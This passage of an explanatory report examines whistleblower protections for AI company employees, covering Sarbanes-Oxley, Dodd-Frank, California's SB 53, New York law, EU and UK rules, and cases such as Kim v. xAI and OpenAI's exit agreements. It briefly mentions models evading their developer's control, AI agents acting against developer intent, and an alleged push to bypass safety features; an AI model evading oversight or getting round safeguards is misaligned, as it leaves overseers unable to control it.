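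Dodd-Frank is more generous than Sarbanes-Oxley. An employee can sue directly in federal court for double the lost pay, and the SEC can pay cash awards for useful information. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only employees who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice-president at a property company, lost his job soon after telling senior managers about suspected securities violations. He had not told the SEC, so Dodd-Frank did not protect him, and he had missed the deadline for a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley.

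The order of Ruth's actions therefore matters. If she emails her manager on Monday, loses her job on Tuesday and writes to the SEC on Wednesday, she can use only Sarbanes-Oxley. If she had written to the SEC on Sunday, she could also use Dodd-Frank.

Neither act lists journalists among the people Ruth can tell. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled against two auditors whom Boeing had fired for giving a Seattle newspaper information about the company's internal controls. That court's decisions bind federal courts in California, so she could lose her job over an accurate news story and have no claim under Sarbanes-Oxley.

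Haugen gave her documents to the SEC, Congress and *The Wall Street Journal*. Of these recipients, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers only the SEC and Congress. No federal whistleblower law protected a report that a recommender system was bad for teenagers, which helps explain why her lawyers' complaints argued that Facebook had misled investors.

### What the investor route leaves out

A company that says nothing about a danger can be safer from whistleblowers than one that makes a misleading claim about it. If Ruth's company had never published a safety figure, its chatbot would still fail in 40% of long conversations about suicide, but she would have much less to report as fraud because the company would not have told anyone otherwise.

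Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", in June 2024. As Sayidali and colleagues summarise it, they complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but the risks they feared were not yet illegal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, gives the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy. That could be dangerous without breaking any existing law, so the report suggests that legislators consider protecting a broader range of disclosures.

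Investor law also measures harm by whether it would matter to someone buying shares. If a company has $200 billion in annual revenue, a dangerous feature that brings in $20 million accounts for 0.01% of it. The feature could seriously harm many children and still matter little to an investor, unless the harm led to lawsuits or a scandal.

The law has another gap for employees of companies that have not sold securities to the public. Sarbanes-Oxley covers employees of listed companies and, since the Supreme Court's decision in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), employees of private firms that work for those companies. It generally does not cover employees of an AI developer that has raised all its money privately. Dodd-Frank protects an employee who reports such a developer to the SEC for defrauding its investors, but not one who tells only a manager. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic will gain Sarbanes-Oxley's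 wider protection if the companies complete their plans to sell shares to the public.

Ruth has a better option in California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. The law covers employees in every industry who have reasonable cause to believe they are disclosing a violation of law, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI. California forbids misleading advertising to consumers. If the company used the 95% figure to promote its chatbot, Ruth can take the test results to the state attorney general without mentioning investors. The states that took Meta to trial in August 2026 also relied on consumer protection law.

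This route also has limits. The law protects employees but not contractors, and Ruth still needs a violation to report. If the company had published nothing, she would again have difficulty identifying one.

### California's law on catastrophic risk

California went further in September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It protects some employees who report a danger even if nobody has broken the law, but the danger has to be enormous. The text, which is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

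- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Ruth's evidence about suicide does not qualify. Even if the chatbot contributed to 200 deaths in a year, the deaths would almost certainly be separate incidents, and none of the three descriptions fits them. LawAI criticises the single-incident rule for this reason, and also notes that the definition excludes even large cyberattacks if a person directs the model to carry them out.

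If the company had instead announced that its model refuses 95% of requests for help with biological weapons, and Ruth's documents showed that it refuses only 60% in long conversations, she might have evidence of a catastrophic risk. She might also have evidence that the company broke the law, because SB 53 forbids the developers it covers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. LawAI considers this the first time employees have been protected for correcting what companies say about their safety frameworks and incident reporting, though the protection applies only if they go to the government.

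Ruth would be wise to report the misleading statement rather than the danger. Only a "covered employee" is protected for reporting a catastrophic risk that involves no violation. SB 53 defines a covered employee as someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That could include anyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team, and a data scientist cannot be sure which reading a court would choose. But any employee can report a violation of SB 53 under the general whistleblower law. Like Haugen, Ruth would be describing a danger as a false statement because the law gives better protection to people who report false statements.

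The company could reply that its statement was reasonable at the time and made in good faith, a defence SB 53 accepts. An analysis by a California State Assembly committee lists this defence among several changes that weakened the bill. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Excluding contractors matters a lot because AI companies often use outside specialists to look for dangerous behaviour in their models. If Ruth did the same tests for an outside firm, SB 53 would probably not protect her.

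Under one of the law's most useful but less obvious provisions, a large developer violates the law if it breaks the framework it must publish for managing catastrophic risk. If the framework promised outside testing before a release and the company skipped it, Ruth could report that without estimating how many people might die. For these companies, SB 53 closes much of the gap that Bommasani and colleagues described three months earlier.

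Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must tell the employee each month what it is doing about the report. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its directors and officers, except any the employee has accused. This could prevent managers from hiding a test result from the board.

An employee who reports anonymously may still be identified. If only five people had access to the results for long conversations, the company could easily guess who reported them. LawAI points out that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to find out. An employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but she must have reasonable cause for her belief to claim protection from retaliation. Someone who reports an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no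 claim under SB 53 if the company identified and fired her.

The remedies vary in strength. A judge can quickly order a company to suspend a dismissal, and an appeal does not put that order on hold. The burden of proof is the same as under Sarbanes-Oxley. But the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in every 11 minutes or less. Such a company has more to fear from the employee's own lawsuit, in which she can claim damages and legal fees.

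It is also unclear what would happen after Ruth's report. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if a company's conduct is dangerous but legal. The public cannot request employees' reports under the state's public records law. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary, which should at least show whether employees are using the law.

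### Which developers cross the computing threshold

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes later training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. "Large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, have stricter duties, including providing the anonymous channel. According to LawAI, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, and only OpenAI counted as large.

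Anthropic was not on that list, though it had supported the bill. On 4 December, its chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's training data. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to a forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic's figure already includes the later stages of training, so the law's broad way of counting operations doesn't bring these models under the law.

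Anthropic may still be covered, because one model above the threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer, even if the company has not released that model. In a reply to the forum post, Vladimir Nesov noted that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more.

For employees, the effect of the threshold depends on what they report. Suppose a company has trained model A with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and model B with 5 × 10²⁵. Model A makes the company a frontier developer. The whistleblower section of SB 53 refers to "foundation models", a broader term that includes both models, so a covered employee can report a catastrophic risk from either. But the ban on misleading statements applies only to "frontier models", meaning those above the threshold, so the company would not break it by misleading the public about model B. If the company had trained only model B,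 SB 53 would not protect its employees for either kind of report.

The company's duty to report serious incidents has the same limit. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said relying on the threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. If so, the law did not cover one of the clearest examples so far of AI agents doing something their developer had not intended.

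AI companies usually keep their computing totals secret, so an employee may not know which side of the computing threshold her employer is on. Ruth might have to learn a trade secret to find out whether the law protects her.

Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations, which would cover both models in the example. The proposal is more credible because McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most developers, since he thinks Anthropic trains models more efficiently. SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. But the lower threshold will go out of date too if developers keep finding ways to train better models with less computing power.

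A computing threshold makes some sense for duties such as writing safety frameworks, which could burden a small company. It makes much less sense for whistleblower protection, because not punishing an employee for an honest report puts very little burden on a small company, and the employee's need for protection does not depend on how much computing the company used.

### New York and the proposals in Congress

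If Ruth worked in New York, she would not have to show that the company had made a misleading statement or that a catastrophe was possible. The state's general whistleblower law protects people, including contractors, who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. According to LawAI, significant harm to even one person can be enough. Ruth could report the chatbot's failures in conversations about suicide even if the company had never published a figure. She would therefore have more protection for disclosing the same documents in New York than in California, where several of the largest AI companies have their headquarters.

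New York also has a law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. Like SB 53, it sets transparency duties for large developers. Once those duties apply, the state's general whistleblower law will protect employees who report breaches of them. Most other states protect only reports of legal violations, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

Congress has considered a national rule closer to New York's. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. Employees could report inside the company or to the government, and the company could not force them to take a dispute to private arbitration instead of court. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons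 proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time including contractors.

Federal law has used this wording for decades to protect federal employees who report "substantial and specific" dangers. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking up. Ruth's disclosure of the 60% figure would probably qualify, because a chatbot that gives unsafe replies to people considering suicide is a specific danger, and her documents show how often it happens.

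A third proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, could help or hurt a whistleblower. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it in June 2026. The draft has its own whistleblower protections, but Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. If a court decided that this ban covered SB 53, Californian employees could lose some of that law's protection. New York's general law would be much safer from the ban because it does not single out AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

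All three were still proposals in late August 2026, so an AI company employee deciding whether to speak out had to rely on the older federal laws and any protection her state offered.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

If Ruth worked in the company's Dublin office, the EU's Whistleblower Directive would give her more choice about whom to tell. She could go to an authority without first reporting inside the company. She could also go to the press if she had reported to an authority and it had not acted in time, or if she reasonably believed that the public was in imminent or obvious danger. The directive also covers contractors, job applicants and relatives whom the company might punish at work. If the company punished her, it would have to prove that it had another reason.

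The directive protects reports of breaches of EU law in listed fields, including consumer protection, product safety and privacy. The EU's AI Act added itself to the list, with effect from 2 August 2026. Bommasani and colleagues note that the act also gives people a right to complain to the national authorities that supervise AI products. But an employee can only report a breach of a duty that already applies, and the act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose staff, do not apply yet. Until they do, its rules for general-purpose models are more useful to people at AI developers.

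Those rules have a lower computing threshold than California's. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold Anthropic has proposed for the United States. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, opened a secure channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Ruth could use it if her company had given the office the 95% figure and withheld the results for long conversations.

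The directive still requires a breach of EU law, so like Sarbanes-Oxley it gives little protection to someone who reports a danger that no rule covers. The United Kingdom's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 gives more, because it protects workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety if they reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. Ruth's results would very likely qualify, though no British law mentions chatbots' replies to people considering suicide. A worker who wins an unfair dismissal claim on these grounds can receive compensation without the usual cap.

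British law also protects workers who go to the press, but only if they reasonably believe the information is substantially true, they are not acting for personal gain, and the disclosure is reasonable in the circumstances. In most cases, they must also have raised the matter with their employer or a regulator first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

### The arguments over wider protection

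The case for wider protection starts with how little companies publish. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. The developers averaged 47% for disclosing risks and 31% for disclosing what they did to reduce them. If a developer publishes a safety claim but not the underlying evidence, an employee may be the only person who can tell a regulator that the evidence contradicts the claim.

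Narrow laws also discourage people who would qualify for protection. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 5% chance that her company's model could help someone kill 1,000 people. Before she reports this, she has to decide whether it is a "foreseeable and material risk" under SB 53, which is a question for a lawyer. If she wrongly concludes that it is, she may lose her job. Many sensible people in her position would keep quiet, including some whom the law would protect.

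Companies object that wider protection would expose their trade secrets. The records behind a safety figure may include code, training methods or product plans that a competitor would like to see. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that some safety organisations, including some that AI firms fund, also warn that states could make leading developers less competitive by requiring too much transparency.

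The law treats telling a regulator differently from telling a competitor. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has protected people from liability under trade-secret law if they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. SB 53 requires the attorney general to consider trade secrets before passing an employee's report to other parts of government. Ruth also does not need to hand over any code. The results for short and long conversations, with the number of conversations in each group, would fit on one page.

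This answer works less well for dangers that are legal, since the 2016 act protects only people who report suspected violations. If Congress passes Grassley's bill, it should also ensure that trade-secret law protects the same disclosures. Otherwise an employee could be protected from dismissal for reporting a danger but still be sued over the documents that prove it.

Secrecy also has a drawback that companies tend not to mention. Katyal (2019) wrote in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that many algorithms are hard to examine because they are private property, and proposed whistleblower protection as one way around this. She was mainly concerned with discrimination, but her argument applies equally to safety claims. If a company could defeat any disclosure by calling the evidence a trade secret, it could make whatever claims it liked about systems that nobody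 else could inspect. Bommasani and colleagues add that the industry is young enough to become more open with little harm to innovation or security, though this argument is least persuasive for details of how a model works.

Security is a more serious objection. Haugen's documents could embarrass Facebook, but few of them would have helped anyone build a weapon. A document showing how to get a model to help with a biological weapon could do far more harm than the company's misleading statement about the model. This is a good reason not to protect employees who publish such a document in full, but it does not justify punishing an employee who gives it to an official with the right expertise, or who tells the public that the company ignored a failed test but leaves out how to repeat it.

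Governments would have to get better at receiving these reports. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not require the state's external channels to offer anonymity or confidentiality, and that the agencies need access to specialists who can assess the reports. An employee with dangerous information has good reason to hesitate if the office receiving it might leak it or fail to understand it.

Employees can also be wrong. Ruth's 60% might come from an old version of the chatbot, or from test conversations her colleagues made unusually difficult to find weaknesses. Investigating a mistaken report takes time, and if the report becomes public it can damage a company that did nothing wrong. Wider protection would probably bring more accurate reports but also more mistaken ones, which is the same trade-off as in setting a classifier's threshold.

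Suppose a narrow law produces ten reports a year, eight of them correct, and a wider law produces 20, of which 12 are correct. The wider law reveals four more real problems but also produces six more false alarms. It is the better law if missing a real problem does more than one and a half times as much harm as investigating a false one. For a chatbot that talks to people considering suicide, missing a real problem surely does many times as much harm.

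Most whistleblower laws already deal with mistakes sensibly by requiring a reasonable belief, which rules out invention and wild guesses but allows for honest error. Ruth would meet that standard if she had read the test's description and checked which version of the chatbot it covered. Her claim would be weaker if she had only seen one number on a colleague's screen.

Employers reasonably worry that some people will report a problem because they expect to lose their jobs anyway. A company that was about to dismiss Ruth for poor work would find it harder to do so the day after she complained to the attorney general, but it could still dismiss her if it had records of the poor work from before the complaint. Extending protection to contractors could also burden developers, who Bommasani and colleagues note might need extra reporting channels and legal arrangements for them. That burden is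 small for a company that already runs a reporting channel for its own staff, and outside testers are among the people most likely to know that a published safety figure is wrong.

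## Secrecy agreements, retaliation and rewards: what decides whether insiders speak

An employee with full legal protection may still decide to say nothing. She could win a retaliation case and still spend a long time out of work. She may also have signed a contract that she thinks forbids her to speak, or own shares that she could lose. Most whistleblowers can expect little in return beyond the chance that somebody will fix the problem.

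### What 30 known cases have in common

Most evidence on how insiders decide whether to speak comes from outside the AI industry. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, which works with whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Beri typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the motive.

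If the sources did not settle a point, the study gives a range. For example, 15 of the 30 people had a postgraduate degree and the education of another five was unknown, so the share with a postgraduate degree is 50 to 67%.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Had a moral motive, alone or with others | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
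| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |

Half of these people first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually took it outside. Internal channels may often have failed them, but both lists would also leave out most people whose managers fixed the problem at once, because those people would rarely become well known.

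Whistleblowers have reason to present their motives as noble. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by using several accounts of each case and comparing the whistleblower's incentives with those of colleagues who kept quiet. The 27% figure for financial motives is still a poor guide to how far financial rewards could encourage people to speak, because only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal procedure that might have paid them.

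The study's main weakness is that it includes only people who spoke. Suppose 200 employees discover wrongdoing. Ten of the 100 who expect retaliation speak, as do 30 of the 100 who don't. Fear has cut the share who speak from 30% to 10%, but a researcher who interviewed only the 40 whistleblowers would find that a quarter had feared retaliation and might conclude that fear matters little. Beri and Baker recorded fear of retaliation in at least 43% of their cases, but nobody can work out from that how many other people it silenced.

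The retaliation rate is probably also higher among famous whistleblowers than among whistleblowers in general, because journalists are more likely to write about someone who lost everything than about someone who kept their job. The sample is also small. Even if the 30 whistleblowers had been chosen at random, 17 cases of retaliation would give a 95% interval of about 39% to 74%.

Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for a government office that would receive reports about AI companies:

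- pay whistleblowers a large percentage of any penalty
- set penalties high enough that breaking the law does not pay
- forbid retaliation
- offer witness protection to people who receive threats of violence
- accept anonymous reports
- protect whistleblowers' identities against hackers
- employ enough staff to process reports well
- publicise the programme
- build trust in it, for example through endorsements from officials and industry leaders
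- advise people who are unsure whether what they have seen breaks the law.

The last would help someone in Ruth's position most, since she would otherwise have to pay a lawyer to tell her which laws apply.

### Contracts that buy silence

Technology companies usually ask their staff to sign a confidentiality agreement, which forbids them to reveal the company's information. A non-disparagement agreement goes further, because the person who signs it promises not to criticise the company, even if the criticism is true and contains no secrets.

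In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and that those who refused could lose their vested equity. Vested equity is a stake in the company that an employee has already earned, so OpenAI was threatening to take back past pay. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later testified in New York, refused to sign, although he said the equity he risked made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

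Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents and that he was embarrassed by it. The company dropped the provision and released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them. Altman's point that OpenAI never used the provision is weaker than it sounds, because the company never needs to carry out the threat if everyone who cares about their equity signs and keeps quiet.

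The anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers who complained to the SEC that summer relied on the agency's Rule 21F-17. The rule forbids anyone from impeding a person who wants to contact the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A company can therefore break the rule without suing or firing anybody. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to whistleblower awards. OpenAI answered that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

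SEC Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC, so it would not have helped an OpenAI employee who wanted to warn a newspaper about a dangerous model.

Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a director of public policy whom Facebook dismissed in 2017. In her memoir *Careless People*, published on 11 March 2025, she accused executives of sexual harassment and described censorship tools that Facebook had developed for the Chinese market but decided not to use. She had also sent the SEC a 78-page complaint accusing the company of misleading investors. Meta took her to private arbitration over the non-disparagement clause in her severance agreement. In the week the book came out, an emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, ordered her not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental" comments about the company, its officers, directors or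 employees.

Meta did not have to prove that anything in the book was false, although it would have had to in a US libel case, so the order is not evidence about the book's accuracy. Gowen concluded that Meta would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without the order. Meta called the book a mix of old, previously reported claims and false accusations about executives. The accusations, if false, could have done lasting damage, but it is hard to see how the old claims could have.

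The arbitrator's order barred Wynn-Williams from promoting her book but did not bind her publisher, and by late March the book topped *The New York Times* bestseller list. On 9 April she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee, whose chairman, Chuck Grassley, wrote to Zuckerberg about allegations that Meta was trying to silence her. The arbitration probably helped sell the book, but it may still have deterred other insiders, most of whom have no publisher and could not expect a Senate hearing.

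Arbitration also keeps evidence out of public view, and employees often agree to it when they take a job. Law360's *9th Circ. Says SpaceX Firing Fight Can Stay Out Of Arbitration* describes an exception. Eight former SpaceX employees say the company fired them for complaining about Elon Musk's sexually charged social media posts, and in November 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that they could take their claims to court. The exception covers disputes about sexual harassment, so an engineer who complains about a chatbot's answers on explosives could not normally use it.

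### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim is suing xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in open court, so anyone can read his allegations. His lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) in Santa Clara County, California, on 9 June. Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees, and built the software it used to collect training data and evaluate its models. The company promoted him that December, and he began reporting to Jimmy Ba, one of its founders.

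Kim says that in the same month he started complaining that xAI devoted too few resources to safety. In January 2025, he warned that Grok could give people usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons. In July, he proposed tougher tests for biological risks and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions. He also studied bias in Grok with Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, and in August he sent the legal department a report that Grok discriminated against certain racial groups.

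On Friday 12 September, Kim updated Musk on the project. On Monday, Ba told Kim it was "not working out" and fired him. Kim and Hendrycks had planned to demonstrate their work that week. Kim called Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected that there was no basis for the dismissal. According to Kim, Hendrycks argued with Ba again that night and told Kim afterwards that Ba kept changing his reason for the firing.

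The timing is suspicious, and would be more so if the explanations for the firing changed. Kim also alleges that Ba called AI safety "useless" and said that "AI will kill us all anyway". If Ba said this, it would show what he thought of the work but would not prove why he fired Kim. Hendrycks is the obvious witness because he took part in the call, but he is not neutral, since he founded the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that made Kim its president shortly before the lawsuit. Emails and messages from September 2025 would be more persuasive than either man's memory.

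Kim makes five claims under California law: two of retaliation under the Labor Code, and one each of wrongful dismissal, unfair competition and bad faith. In the bad-faith claim, he alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop his equity from vesting. For his main claim, he needs to show that he had reasonable cause to believe he was reporting a violation of law. SB 53 could not help him because Newsom signed it after the dismissal.

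Kim's lawyers cite several laws that he thought xAI might be breaking. One is a federal ban on teaching people to make explosives, but it applies only if the teacher knows that the learner intends violence, and a chatbot company rarely knows a particular user's intentions. Another is a California declaration that AI should not discriminate, which reads more like a principle than a rule a company can break. Consumer law may suit him better. Kim says he believed that xAI was misrepresenting Grok to consumers as safe and unbiased. This would make his case a direct challenge to a safety claim, though his lawyers do not identify which statement he meant.

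After Kim left, Grok produced sexual images of real people, including minors, without their consent. His lawyers call his concerns "remarkably prescient". As Bloomberg reported, the company said in January 2026 that it had disabled Grok's ability to make sexualised images of real people and was "committed to making X a safe platform for everyone." The scandal supports Kim's general complaint about resources, which he first made after xAI released an image generator, but it does not confirm his specific warnings about weapons and race.

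xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). No public answer to the allegations, and no ruling, appears to have followed by early December.

Kim repeated his account to the New York City Council on 16 October. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports that Kim also testified that xAI had pressured him to bypass safety features, an allegation missing from his lawsuit. Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a SpaceX government relations manager, testified that she did not know about his firing. Julie Menin told reporters afterwards that she believed Castillo Madrid was lying under oath. Castillo Madrid's answer was surprising because the lawsuit had been in the news for four months, but proving perjury would require evidence of what she knew.

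### What the SEC pays, and whether money helps

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of what it collects, but only if their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. If Ruth's documents led the SEC to collect $50 million from her company for misleading investors, she would receive between $5 million and $15 million.

Few people who send tips to the SEC are paid for them. In the 2024 financial year, the agency received about 24,980 tips and made awards to 47 people, or about one for every 530 tips. At those odds, the chance of a $10 million award is worth about $19,000. This estimate is crude, because awards usually come years after the tip and some people send many tips. An insider with documents also has a much better chance than most. But Ruth might have to weigh the chance of an award against equity worth millions.

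Beri and Baker therefore suggest paying AI whistleblowers a higher percentage of the penalty than the SEC does, unless the penalties are large enough to make up the difference. They add that the award must be smaller than the penalty, because otherwise a company and an employee could break the law together, report it and split the profit. California's SB 53 offers no award. If it paid 30% of its maximum penalty, the award would be $300,000, less than many researchers at leading AI companies earn in a year.

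There is reasonable evidence that rewards bring in more reports. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments which found that people are more likely to report wrongdoing if they can earn money by doing so. They also note that the SEC's whistleblower programme led to more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. However, some of those whistleblowers might have come forward without payment.

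Critics worry that rewards also attract weak or false reports. Beri and Baker reply that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed. Suppose a company can save $10 million by breaking a rule, and the fine is $100 million. If the regulator fines 30% of companies that break the rule and wrongly fines 5% of those that obey it, breaking the rule adds $25 million to a company's expected fines, so obeying is cheaper. If false reports raised the share of wrongful fines to 25%, breaking the rule would add only $5 million, and the company would save money by breaking it.

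This is a good argument for careful investigation, but false reports take up investigators' time even when they fail. Beri and Baker cite one estimate that the SEC's programme has 30 to 50 staff, or roughly 500 to 830 tips per person in 2024. With that workload, somebody could easily overlook the one page of results that Ruth sent. Rewards could bring in more good reports, but without enough colleagues to share the work, staff could also miss more of them.

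Payment might also weaken people's moral reasons for speaking, and the experimental evidence on this conflicts. Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 drug-industry whistleblowers whose lawsuits could earn them 15 to 25% of the money recovered. Their three main motives were integrity, justice and altruism. These motives were self-reported, but they suggest that a reward need not drive away people who care about the harm. Half of the whistleblowers reported stress-related health problems, so even someone with good motives may need the money.

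Paying employees a percentage of the penalty can also give them a financial reason to wait, because the penalty is likely to be larger the longer a fraud continues. A fixed payment for early reports would be safer when a chatbot is giving dangerous answers.

### Company whistleblowing policies

Internal policies matter because half of the people in Beri and Baker's sample went to their own organisation first. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, five months after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy offers staff an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and confirms that they can go to government agencies.

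The same month, Anthropic published a version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks. In it, the company promised an anonymous way to report breaches of the framework and ruled out non-disparagement terms that would keep people from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI's policy covers more kinds of wrongdoing, but Anthropic's promise is more useful to someone who wants to warn the public about a danger that is legal.

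In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, reviewed seven leading AI developers and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. SB 53's rules on internal channels do not require companies to publish how many reports they receive.

A written policy is itself a safety claim, and outsiders can't tell from the text whether the company follows it. Kim says he took his concerns to his supervisor, the safety adviser, the legal department and Musk, and lost his job anyway. A company could give better evidence by publishing each year how many safety reports it received, how many it found to be correct, and how many of the people who reported under their own names still worked there 12 months later.

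### What to infer from silence

How strongly insiders' silence supports a company's safety claim depends on how likely they would have been to speak up if the claim were false.

Suppose that 50 of 100 safety claims are false and that nobody reports a true one by mistake. If insiders have safe channels and report 40 of the false claims, 10 of the 60 unreported claims are false, so the absence of a report lowers the chance that a claim is false from 50% to 17%. If fear and contracts cut the number of reports to five, 45 of the 95 unreported claims are false, and the absence of a report lowers that chance only to 47%.

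Whether anyone speaks also depends on how many people know. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes whistleblower programmes among six ways for governments to check that AI developers follow agreed rules. It describes these programmes as simple and ready to use, but says their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are. If each person who knows has a 2% chance of speaking, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks is about 10% with five people and about 98% with 200.

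But colleagues rarely decide independently. If all 200 have signed the same non-disparagement agreement and hold shares in the same company, a single reason may keep them all quiet, and the chance that at least one speaks could be far below 98%. Perhaps five people have seen Ruth's test results, so a lack of complaints would be almost no evidence that the company's 95% figure is fair.

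## What courts found when company claims were tested

Insiders' silence matters less once a company is in court, because discovery in a US lawsuit requires each side to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. If California sued Ruth's employer over its 95% figure, the state could ask for every test behind it, including the results for long conversations, even if Ruth had never complained. But the state's lawyers would need to know what to ask for, and an insider's tip could save them months of searching.

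Executives also have to answer questions. New Mexico's lawyers questioned Mark Zuckerberg under oath before a trial in September 2026 and played the video recording to the jury, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta*. Meta's lawyers could cross-examine the state's witnesses. Jurors may then have to rule on specific statements one at a time.

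New Mexico took Meta to trial twice in 2026 and won both cases, the first over child safety and the second over Facebook's promises about personal data and harmful content.

### The child safety verdict

The state filed the child safety case in December 2023, and a jury in Santa Fe heard its consumer protection claims from 2 February to 24 March 2026. CBS News reported that jurors had to decide whether users had been misled by specific statements about safety from Zuckerberg, Instagram's head Adam Mosseri and Meta's global head of safety, Antigone Davis.

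The jury found that Meta had willfully broken New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times. Hughes reports that the jury counted 37,500 violations for unfair or deceptive practices and a similar number for unconscionable ones, which take advantage of people's lack of knowledge to a grossly unfair degree. Meta owed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, or $375 million in total.

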